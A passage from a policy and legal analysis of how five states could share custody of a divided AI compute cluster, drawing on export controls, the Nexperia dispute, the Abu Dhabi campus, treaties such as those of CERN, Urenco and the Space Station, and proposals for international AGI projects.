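An export licence can impose duties that continue after the chips arrive. It can limit who may use them, or require the buyer to report on its customers or admit inspectors. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can change, suspend or revoke a licence, and a buyer often needs new permission to pass controlled chips on to someone else. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

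These conditions apply to people and companies, not to the machines. Ansari points out that export controls assume a government can verify who uses the chips after the sale, detect diversion through other countries, and stop banned customers from renting similar computing elsewhere. The controls don't give it any of these abilities. If a buyer with no business in the United States ignores a condition, the US government can refuse its next order and forbid American companies to send engineers or software updates, but the installed chips will keep running.

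### Powers that could override a division

Even if the five states divide their cluster by treaty and contract, each government still has domestic laws it could use against the company running the site. The table gives examples from the United States, the European Union and China.

| Power | United States | European Union and member states | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand data | CLOUD Act (2018) | E-evidence Regulation (2023) | Data Security Law (2021) |
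| Redirect production in an emergency | Defense Production Act (1950) | EU Chips Act (2023); national laws such as the Dutch Goods Availability Act (1952) | National Defence Mobilisation Law (2010) |
| Take property | Needs legal authority and just compensation under the Constitution | National laws, with fair compensation under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | Foreign Investment Law (2019) allows it in special circumstances, with compensation |
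| Require secrecy | Court orders that forbid a provider to tell its customer | Confidentiality rules in the E-evidence Regulation | National Intelligence Law (2017) |
| Resist foreign orders | Providers can ask a court to cancel some conflicting orders | General Data Protection Regulation (2016) and Data Act (2023) | Data Security Law and Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) |

The CLOUD Act requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data are stored. It grew out of a dispute over a warrant that American prosecutors obtained in 2013 for a customer's emails, which Microsoft stored in Dublin. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant did not cover emails stored abroad, and Congress then passed the Act.

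If an American company stored model weights for state B, American investigators could therefore seek a copy without entering B, though they would normally need a warrant based on evidence of a crime. The copy would be useless if only B had the decryption key, because the Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt what they store. The Act also gives investigators no power to run or stop a cluster. The EU's E-evidence Regulation similarly lets judicial authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data for a criminal case.

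Operating records are easier to obtain than weights, since the company needs them for billing. According to Ansari, cloud companies already collect data on hardware type, hours of chip use, electricity consumption and network traffic. In cooperative settings, software has recognised AI training from such data with 95% accuracy. A government with power over the operator could learn when its partners were training models, even at sites abroad.

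Storing copies in more countries lets more governments demand the data. SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, used to keep a duplicate of its records in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records held there. SWIFT later opened a centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe no longer had to be copied to the United States. The five states would have a similar reason to divide their backups.

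Emergency powers can let a government decide whose work a data centre does first. Under the US Defense Production Act, the President can require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to perform them before other work. A company that wilfully refuses risks a fine of $10,000, and its managers risk up to a year in prison. A company that complies is not liable for damages to customers whose contracts it breaks as a result. If A had such a law and the operator gave A's army priority, B to E might have no remedy in A's courts, even with a contractual right to four fifths of the computing. The act does not specify whether the government could use this power over servers abroad, and Congress has to renew most of its provisions periodically.

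President Biden relied on the same act in 2023 when he ordered companies to report large training runs and computing clusters. The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations a second, with network links above 100 gigabits a second. A site with 240,000 H100s would have had more than twice the computing capacity in that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Ansari regards the order as proof that governments can administer this kind of reporting.

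The EU's nearest equivalent applies to chip factories rather than data centres. In a declared supply crisis, the Chips Act lets the European Commission require some publicly supported factories to prioritise urgently needed products. China's mobilisation law goes further by letting the state requisition civilian resources for defence.

A government that requisitions property takes temporary use of it, while one that expropriates property takes ownership. Both usually require legal authority. In 1952, the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority when he seized American steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Compensation would do little to protect the other four states, because they would be paid for the chips but lose control of the site.

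A government can also give orders to a data centre's operator without taking ownership. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister, with a judge's approval, issue a national security notice requiring a telecommunications operator to take specified steps. The operator may not reveal the notice without permission. Whether the law covers an AI data centre would depend on the services the centre provides. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work and keep its secrets. The EU has less power of this kind because national security remains the responsibility of its member states.

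Secrecy orders are especially dangerous to a scheme that relies on detection. If A secretly ordered the operator to copy a model, the operator could not lawfully warn the other four states, and its routine reports to them might have to omit the copying. Those states would need their own inspectors, and they should receive attestations directly from the chips, not through the operator's systems.

Several of these laws also conflict with one another. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to guard against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. A company with sites in both places may receive an order that it can obey only by breaking another country's law, and it will probably obey whichever government can penalise it more heavily.

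### The Nexperia dispute

Two governments recently gave conflicting orders to Nexperia, a company that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its headquarters are in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then sends them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, package them and test them.

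On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order covering Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act. No minister had used the act since it came into force in 1952, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The government accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company he controlled. Zhang denies this. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future in Europe (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The order could last up to a year.

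Many reports described this as a seizure. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), Karremans insisted that the state had not taken over the company and was only a supervisor that could stop harmful decisions. The difference soon mattered little to Wingtech. On 1 October, some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles company disputes. The chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. In *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the court stresses that Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares, though it has temporarily lost its majority of the votes.

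China responded on 4 October by requiring export licences for products leaving Nexperia's Chinese sites. The resulting shortage forced Honda and other carmakers to halt some production, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. The Chinese subsidiaries also stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen, and headquarters stopped sending them wafers, saying the subsidiaries had not paid.

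The United States also had leverage over Nexperia. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the United States had brought the company under its trade restrictions at about the same time, although the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) mentions efforts to exempt Nexperia from the American "Affiliates Rule", which extends restrictions on a listed company to firms it owns.

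The US and Chinese governments announced on 1 November that exports would resume. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites, and the court's measures remained in force.

In February 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended. By March, Nexperia's Chinese arm had announced it was making its own chips without the European wafers. In May, a court in Dongguan accepted a claim by Wingtech for 8 billion yuan (about €1 billion) against Nexperia and three of its managers. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) reports that Wingtech relied on China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and asked the court either to have the Dutch measures reversed or to give it full ownership of Nexperia's main Dutch company free of charge.

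In August the same court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries until 2029. The freeze covers 2.14 billion yuan of assets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. Nexperia says it has no control over those businesses. Wingtech has also lost access to parts of Nexperia. Those parts hold most of the 57% of Wingtech's assets that its auditor could not verify.

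The dispute was still unresolved in mid-November 2026. Nexperia had begun a $2 billion claim against Wingtech in Amsterdam, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (*Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million, and banned it from interfering in Nexperia's daily business (Nieuws.nl, *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan*). Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). Meanwhile, the court-appointed director and the administrator were looking for investors who might buy a stake, possibly a majority one (Nieuws.nl, *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen*).

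The most useful lesson for a divided cluster is that each government got its way on its own territory and had trouble elsewhere. The Netherlands could take control of the company away from its foreign owner without buying any shares, but could not make the Chinese subsidiaries obey headquarters. China could stop exports from the company's Chinese sites, but could not put Zhang back in charge. The dispute also shows that an old law may have consequences that no investor has planned for.

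The comparison with AI is limited because Nexperia's factories depended on each other. Its Chinese plants needed wafers from Europe, and its European customers needed chips from China, so both sides suffered quickly and had a reason to bargain. A data centre with working chips and a complete model needs no daily deliveries from abroad, so a government that seized one would feel much less pressure to bargain.

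A model divided by layers would be closer to Nexperia's case, because no site could run it alone. But the mutual dependence at Nexperia did not last. The Chinese arm announced its own production within about five months of the split, and a state with some of a model's layers could similarly train replacements for the rest. However, Nexperia makes cheap chips with old technology, so its case is weak evidence of how long it would take to replace part of a frontier model.

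### The American campus in Abu Dhabi

A planned campus in Abu Dhabi would divide control of AI computing between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The two governments announced the 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025. According to OpenAI's announcement that month, the Emirati company G42 would build a 1-gigawatt cluster there called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. At the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, that would power about 185,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat less than each state's share in the five-state example.

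| Role | Who has it under the announced plan | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | United Arab Emirates | Access to the site and its electricity |
| Builder and local partner | G42 | Use and maintenance of the buildings |
| Operators of Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle | Jobs, user accounts and access to OpenAI's models |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia | New chips, spare parts and technical support |
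| Export licensing | US Commerce Department | Further deliveries and, through orders to American companies, their services |

G42 also has close ties to the host government. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it meet security and reporting requirements. The UAE may therefore have some control over some of the chips through their owner as well as their location.

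Either government could interrupt the cluster. The UAE could cut the cluster's electricity within minutes. The US government could order OpenAI and Oracle to withdraw their service, as it showed when it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable, and it could deny the cluster new chips. No public document describes a remote switch that would let the US stop the chips already there.

If the arrangement between the two governments broke down, the UAE would have the buildings and the machines, and G42's engineers could try to install their own software. The United States would have the trained staff and the supply of new chips. OpenAI's models would be at risk only if their weights were on the site in a form that the Emirates could read. The arrangement therefore gives each side a way to punish the other, but it does not require both to consent before a job runs. Other countries that use the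 campus would have no formal say.

### Who can compel whom among the five states

Now suppose that one company, headquartered in A, operates all five sites through a subsidiary in each country, and that a firm in B designs the chips. The states have equal shares of the machines, but their legal positions differ greatly.

| Government | Site on its own territory | Operator's parent company | Chip designer | The other four sites |
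|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, through the parent company |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Only by withholding chips, parts and updates |
| C | Yes | No | No | No |
| D | Yes | No | No | No |
| E | Yes | No | No | No |

A's government could serve an order on the parent company's directors at their headquarters. The parent owns the subsidiaries and can replace their managers, but it may not need to replace them. If its central technicians hold administrator credentials for every site, they can suspend accounts, copy files and start jobs in B, C, D and E within minutes. A can therefore control all 1.2 million H100-equivalents through the parent, even though the subsidiaries are legally separate companies. With a secrecy order, it could do so before the other governments found out.

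The host states could resist by forbidding their local subsidiaries to obey and having the subsidiaries' staff disconnect the central administrators. If only C did this, A would be left with four fifths of the cluster. If all four hosts did it in time, A would have only its own fifth. Local managers at Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries were able to ignore their headquarters for more than a year because they had the support of the local authorities, physical control of the factories and their own staff to run them. A data centre whose engineers all work abroad might stop as soon as C cut the connection.

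Working multi-party locks would also limit what A gained, since the parent company could give A the machines but not the other states' signatures. This protection would disappear if the company also ran the signing devices. For example, if C and D kept theirs in the operator's cloud for convenience, A could order the parent to sign with both and add its own signature, which would satisfy a three-of-five rule. Each state should therefore keep its signing device in its own building, run by an agency that takes no orders from the operator.

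A stronger arrangement would have five operators with five different parent companies, each employing local administrators. A could then command only its own operator, although B could still restrict supplies to everyone. Separate operators would be expensive, because each would need engineers able to run a frontier cluster, and work would be somewhat slower than if one company managed all the sites. The states would also have to watch for mergers, because if A's operator bought D's, A would gain some control over D's site without sending anyone across the border. The states could instead use a joint operator and try to protect it by treaty, for example by making it immune from national orders.

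## Treaties and jointly run organisations

To protect a joint operator from national orders, all five states would have to give up powers they have over every other company. The host would give up the most, because its police can reach the machines. International organisations obtain such concessions through host-state agreements, which are treaties that limit what a government may do to an organisation on its territory. No government has signed one for a jointly controlled AI cluster, but most of the clauses such an agreement would need already exist in treaties about laboratories, uranium, spacecraft and foreign data centres.

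### What a host has to promise

The treaty must settle who owns the chips. If A owns the 240,000 chips on its soil, it can leave the agreement with them and claim that it has taken nothing from anyone. If a joint organisation owns every chip and A seizes those on its soil, A takes property that belongs partly to the other four states, and they can demand compensation or keep A's share of what remains. But ownership does not guarantee access. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central-bank reserves, which Russia still owned.

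The organisation also needs inviolable premises, which officials may not enter without its consent. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the border between Switzerland and France, the police need the Director-General's permission to enter, though they may assume they have it in a fire.

Barring the host country's police from a site does not guarantee its electricity supply. Under the 1947 agreement on the United Nations headquarters in New York, American authorities must use their powers to secure the site's electricity and water and, during an interruption, treat its needs as equal to those of essential government agencies. A 260-megawatt data centre would need a similar clause, but a government would find it much harder to honour in a power shortage than one covering an office complex.

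The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges makes UN assets immune from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation, "whether by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action". "Legislative" matters most for the five states because it covers a law that A's parliament passes after the chips have arrived.

Staff also need protection. CERN's founding convention forbids them to take instructions from any government and forbids member states to try to influence them. Host agreements usually add immunity from prosecution for official acts, without which A could jail a technician who refused to copy a model.

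These clauses protect what is on the site, but A could still order the operator's parent company to start a job in C. Each of the five states would therefore have to promise not to compel the operator, its parent or its suppliers to run, copy or conceal anything, wherever the machines are. Standard host agreements do not go this far, because organisations like CERN have no parent company.

### How a host can stop work without seizing anything

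ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Its premises are inviolable, but its founding agreement requires it to follow French law on nuclear safety and licensing. In January 2022, the French nuclear regulator withheld permission for the next stage of assembly until ITER answered questions about safety.

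The regulator had good reason to check a nuclear reactor, but a host that wanted to interrupt a training run could use fire rules or environmental permits in the same way. The five states would have to list the national laws that still apply on the site and let an outside expert review any order to close the site.

ITER's agreement also lets every member except the host, the European side, withdraw after ten years. When the reactor shuts down, France takes over the site to dismantle it. That rule makes sense for radioactive machinery that nobody else wants, but applied to chips it would give the host, A, what it would gain by seizing them.

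### Joint control of uranium enrichment

Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for power stations, is the closest parallel to the five states' situation. Enrichment can also produce material for bombs. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop the technology together, and Urenco has a plant in each of the three countries. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German energy companies own the rest.

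Under the treaty, a joint committee of the three governments decides unanimously on matters such as safeguards and technology transfer, while Urenco runs the plants from day to day. However, Urenco is an ordinary company without CERN's immunities, so each government keeps its usual legal powers over the plant on its territory.

Urenco's plant in New Mexico shows that even a powerful host country may accept limits on how it uses a plant. In a 1992 agreement with the three governments, the United States promised to use their technology only for peaceful purposes, so it has treated the plant's uranium as unavailable for making tritium, a gas used in nuclear warheads. This promise is easier to keep than a similar one about AI would be, because the United States can look for uranium elsewhere and accountants can trace the material.

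Joint control of Urenco did not keep its centrifuge designs secret. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at one of its Dutch subcontractors, copied them in the 1970s and used them to help build Pakistan's enrichment programme. The five states would run the same risk with training methods, which engineers at all the sites would have to know.

### Modules in orbit

Under the 1998 agreement on the International Space Station, each partner has jurisdiction over the modules it registers and over its own citizens on board. If the five states copied this rule directly, A would keep full legal power over the site in A, so the rule would not restrain A.

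The station's exit clause is more useful. A partner must give a year's notice before leaving. If Canada, which supplied the robotic arm, withdraws, it must also make sure the United States can keep using the Canadian equipment, and hand over the spare parts, drawings and software needed to do so. The five states could likewise require a departing member to leave the hardware behind.

Such a clause is easier to enforce in orbit, because the departing government cannot send soldiers to take back its module. The partners also depend on one another physically. Russia's segment helps keep the station in orbit, and the American segment supplies most of its power. The two countries continued to operate it together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. States that share a cluster depend on one another in this way only if they divide the model among their sites.

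### Data embassies

A data embassy gives a foreign state control over servers in the host country. Estonia feared that an invasion or cyberattack could destroy its digital records, so in 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to keep copies in a data centre there. The premises are inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's consent to enter and may not search or requisition them. The two governments wrote a separate treaty because the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations deals with embassies staffed by diplomats. Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021.

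Other countries offer some of this protection through their own laws. Under a 2018 Bahraini law, foreign cloud customers' data can remain subject to the law of their home country. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three options. A foreign government could have a data centre for its exclusive use under a treaty with Saudi Arabia. A company could run a centre under a foreign state's law with that state's agreement. A provider could also serve customers whose data stayed under the law of a designated foreign country.

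A host state's parliament can repeal its own law without asking anyone. If the commitment is in a treaty, the guest state at least has a claim when the host breaks it.

Data embassies also protect a different asset. Estonia mainly wants to keep its records available and private, and it has the originals at home. If Luxembourg seized the servers, it would get encrypted copies of little use to it, whereas a host that seized AI chips would get machines worth billions of dollars that it could use if it broke the locks.

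The five states could make each site a group of data embassies. B, C, D and E would then each own 60,000 of the 240,000 chips on A's soil, and A would own 240,000 chips abroad. If A seized its site, its partners could keep the chips A owned abroad as compensation. But A would still end up with 240,000 chips and the others with 960,000, as if each state had owned the chips on its own soil. Crossed ownership would make it clearer who had broken the law, but it would not change what A could physically take.

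### Duties that courts will and will not enforce

A treaty binds A towards its partners in international law, but whether A's own judges would stop A's police depends on A's constitution. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, though a domestic judge may have to apply the domestic law anyway.

The US Supreme Court drew this distinction clearly in *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans, many of them on death row, because police had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. The Supreme Court accepted that the ruling bound the United States internationally. But it held that American courts could not enforce the ruling without a law from Congress, and Texas executed José Medellín, one of the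 51, that August.

Countries also differ on whether a treaty or a statute prevails when they conflict. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. British courts apply a treaty only as far as Parliament has written it into law, and Parliament can change that law. The Dutch constitution, by contrast, requires judges to set aside a statute that conflicts with treaty provisions binding on everyone. A treaty promise of immunity is therefore more secure in a Dutch court than in an American or British one.

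The kind of immunity matters too. Six of ITER's members signed a separate agreement on its privileges, while the United States protects it under a 1945 American law. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this law gives international organisations only the same immunity as foreign governments, which generally does not cover commercial activities. A joint cluster that sold access to its models could easily fall outside that immunity. The five states would need to set out a broader immunity in the treaty and write it into national law.

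Scher and colleagues point to American precedents for this second step. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to private companies, and amended the Clean Air Act after the US joined the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer. They also suggest that the US government could bring scattered chips into monitored sites by using its constitutional power to take private property with compensation. The same power would let a later government take chips back from a joint organisation, unless the treaty and the law implementing it ruled this out.

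### Most proposals pool the compute

Most plans for an international AI organisation would put more chips under one management. Their main aim is to prevent a race between rival projects or to give smaller countries a share in a large one, with the risk of the host country seizing the chips a secondary concern.

The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, is the clearest case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. The proposal described earlier for an off-switch that about 30% of states could trigger builds on this idea. It would place most frontier compute under an international organisation, which would at first make decisions as the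 European Coal and Steel Community did in the 1950s, with a central authority that could bind national governments.

Belfield proposes four institutions: national regulation of large training runs, an international inspection agency, an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards, and a joint development project led by the United States. Only the joint project would operate a shared cluster, which would be in the United States under American security services. The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting its allies. An ally that disagreed could complain or leave, but could not stop a run.

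Belfield considers spreading the cluster across several countries but sees more drawbacks than benefits. He expects it to cost more, to be harder to secure and monitor, and to make it harder to prove to rivals that no secret training run is under way. He cites a 2022 experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train on separated machines. Newer methods have greatly reduced that slowdown, which weakens his cost argument but not his security argument.

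He also suggests sending finished models to licensed companies or agencies in the member countries, and compares this to a central plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. The comparison doesn't hold for custody, because low-enriched uranium needs much more processing before anyone can make a bomb from it, while a complete set of weights is ready to use.

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have substantial AI resources but cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own. Its "semi-distributed" structure would have fewer core facilities than member states, mainly to bring enough researchers together in one place. The partnership would avoid using chips that are located in non-member states or foreign-owned. The proposal would reduce dependence on outsiders, but it does not settle what would stop host countries from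 taking over the core facilities.

Scher and colleagues would leave large data centres where they are and let private owners keep them. Members would declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve in writing. Both states' consent would be required wherever the chips are, but a host could physically carry out a run without it.

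*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, comes closest to divided custody. Forethought presents it as unfinished and probably wrong in its details. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half the compute would be in the United States and the rest in the other eight countries. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches, and each country would hold part of the encrypted weights. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.

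That means six of the nine would be needed to decrypt the model, so the United States could not do it alone. The other eight could do it without the United States, a striking concession given that the plan gives it 52% of the votes on ordinary matters. But the United States would host half the chips, which is a large share for one country. If the US government seized its sites and unlocked the chips, it could repeat a 90-day training run in 180 days. It could also block a stop signal from abroad, so the kill switches would work better as licences that expire.

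Forethought's draft treaty would make the half-and-half division of computing binding, but it leaves out the kill switches and the divided weights. It also has no clauses on inviolable premises, immunity or withdrawal.

| Proposal | What members control jointly | Who operates it | Where the compute is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | All development of advanced AI | The consortium | Pooled |
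| Organisation with a shared off-switch | Most frontier compute | An international organisation | Pooled |
| US-led partnership (Belfield) | The largest training runs, with the US government deciding | Private contractors | Pooled in the United States |
| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Joint models and research | The partnership | A few core sites |
| US–China agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Limits on training, and inspection | Existing owners | Monitored sites in many countries |
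| AGI project on the Intelsat model (Forethought) | Frontier training, weights and kill switches | Contracted companies | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |

### What Intelsat can teach

Forethought based its model on Intelsat, an international organisation that owned the first global communications satellite system. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites. The United States had 60.1% of the votes at first, but important decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5%.

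The founders reached agreement quickly by making the terms temporary. A conference to replace those terms opened in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's management after a transition that lasted until 1979. The United States, the dominant member, had accepted international control that grew stronger over time, which is encouraging for the smaller members of a joint cluster.

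Forethought's draft treaty could delay the permanent terms until five years after the development of AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. This timing would suit AI less well, because the temporary terms, which favour the United States, would apply throughout the period when control of the cluster matters most.

Intelsat also never faced the same risk of seizure by a host as the five states would, which makes it a poor precedent for protecting a building, though a good one for sharing votes and profits. Its satellites orbited about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, out of reach of any member's police, and members could own the ground stations in their own countries.

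### Minimum terms for the five states

None of these proposals contains all the terms the five states would need. The table combines the useful clauses from the treaties and drafts and adds the missing terms.

| Subject | Minimum term | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A joint organisation owns all chips and weights; hosts own only land and buildings | CERN |
| Premises | No entry without the organisation's consent, except in a fire; the host must help keep the power on | CERN; UN headquarters |
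| Seizure | No search, requisition or expropriation, including under later laws | UN convention of 1946 |
| Staff | People from all five states at every site, immune for official acts and free of government instructions | CERN, apart from the staffing rule |
| Compulsion | No secret or public orders to the operator, its parent or its suppliers to misuse the cluster | Partly the 1992 Urenco agreement |
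| Weights | No site holds a complete copy that its host could read | Forethought's proposal |
| Movement | A shared register of chips and 14 days' notice before any transfer | Scher and colleagues' draft |
| Disputes | Answers within days, then binding arbitration; the accused state has no vote | Scher and colleagues' draft, with a different voting rule |
| Breach | The other states stop signing licences and supplying chips automatically | None |
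| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice; licences for that state's site end when it gives notice | Scher and colleagues' draft, with an earlier cut-off |
| Hardware on exit | The organisation removes or destroys the chips before the withdrawal takes effect | Scher and colleagues' draft, which leaves the work to the departing state; Space Station |
| National law | All five parliaments adopt the terms before any chips arrive | American law on chemical weapons |

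The rule on disputes corrects a weakness in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under that draft, a state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But the council can't find that a state has broken the agreement, or order a surprise inspection, unless both the United States and China agree, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence. The five states could avoid the problem by excluding the accused state from the vote.

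Licences need to be cut off earlier when a state withdraws, because a government that has decided to leave would otherwise keep working chips for a year. Under the draft, the departing state must remove its large clusters from its territory or make them permanently inoperable, while the agreement's technical body and council members supervise. If workers could remove 2,000 chips a day, clearing A's site would take 120 days, and A could stop the work at any point. Cutting off the licences would at least keep the chips locked until they were removed.

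Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries sometimes leave treaties despite the consequences, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger measures left out of their text, such as locks that need approval from several states, or moving important infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate it if its owner withdrew. Moving the infrastructure would protect against unilateral use by its owner, but the host country could then use it unilaterally instead.

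### When the host passes an emergency law

If A's parliament passed a law that requisitioned the site, gave A's army priority on the chips, and forbade staff to tell the other four governments, A would immediately be in breach of the treaty. It would probably argue that an emergency excused the breach, so the treaty should have no general exception for national security. World trade law has such an exception, and the United States relied on it to defend its 2018 steel tariffs. A World Trade Organization panel rejected that defence in 2022, and the United States rejected the panel's ruling.

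A's courts might help if the emergency law was unclear. In 1987, the US Congress ordered the Palestine Liberation Organization to close its offices in the country. One of them was its observer mission to the United Nations, which the 1947 headquarters agreement protected. In 1988, a federal judge kept the mission open because Congress had not clearly said it meant to override the agreement. If it had, the judge would have had to apply the new law.

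In the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States agreed not to use the atomic bomb against another country without each other's consent. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave the American bomb project research and scientists, then lost their part in it after the war. Many members of Congress did not know about the wartime promises when it passed a 1946 law that stopped most of the sharing between the countries. In 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent. If a treaty were public and written into national law, a legislature would at least not break it by accident.

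If A's law explicitly overrode the treaty, A's courts would probably not help unless its constitution ranked treaties above ordinary laws. International courts could rule against A, but they have no police to enforce their rulings. After Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice ordered the hostages' release only 16 days after the United States applied to it. Iran ignored the order, and the hostages were held for a total of 444 days.

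The operating licences would expire sooner than that. If each licence lasted about six days, A's chips would stop within a week of the other states refusing to renew. The secrecy order could delay this by keeping the partners from learning what had happened, so they should stop signing renewals if a daily report from the site is missing, until their inspectors can explain why. A compliant site with a broken connection would lose some working time under this rule.

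After an emergency law, therefore, only the clauses that B, C, D and E carry out on their own territory still work. Their laws should require their signing agencies to stop signing as soon as A interferes with the site, without waiting for a political decision. Otherwise A might persuade two of the four to keep signing, which would give it the three signatures it needs under a three-of-five rule. The same laws could stop deliveries of spare parts and transfer A's share of the organisation to the others.

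None of this helps if A can break the locks. If A's site held a complete model, A could run it by unlocking only about thirty chips, before its partners had agreed on a protest. The clause on weights is therefore more important than any penalty in the treaty, because the states carry it out before a crisis begins, and inspectors can check compliance while A still has a reason to let them in.

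## Why states would join and what would keep them in

A treaty can protect a joint cluster only if governments sign it. After that, a government that hosts a site or can make its own chips will stay only as long as staying looks better than leaving. States that lead in AI will judge this very differently from states that have fallen behind.

### What a leading state gives up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the US–China agreement they propose, the United States would lose its technological lead, industry and financial markets would bear costs, inspections might leak secrets, and everyone would forgo some useful AI capabilities. A joint cluster would require its leading member to give up less, because training could continue. But the leader would have to explain its training plans to foreign key-holders, and in a crisis it could not use the cluster without asking them.

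In return, the leader would get limits on everyone else, which it cannot get by holding back alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A government that fears its rivals more than the technology will conclude that it should not join. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

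Countries with few chips have less to give up by joining. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the MIRI Technical Governance Team would attract them with access to the coalition's clusters for approved uses. Richer members would pay for most of the early monitoring. Countries that stayed out could not buy advanced chips, and members might ban imports of their AI services.

### Why a state that is behind wants a veto

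If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can grow quickly. Aarne and Petrie warn that other states might then be unable to catch up while the growth lasts, and that the leader might develop weapons that defeat those states' nuclear deterrents. A state that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI would have a reason to use force before it lost its military advantage. A veto over the leader's computing would give that state a peaceful alternative.

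Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises a leading state could make. A "balance of power" guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead. A "sovereignty" guarantee lets the leader advance but commits it not to threaten other states' security.

They list several ways to preserve the balance of power:

| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Limit the model size, data or computation used in training | Algorithms keep improving, and a state with more chips can improve its own faster |
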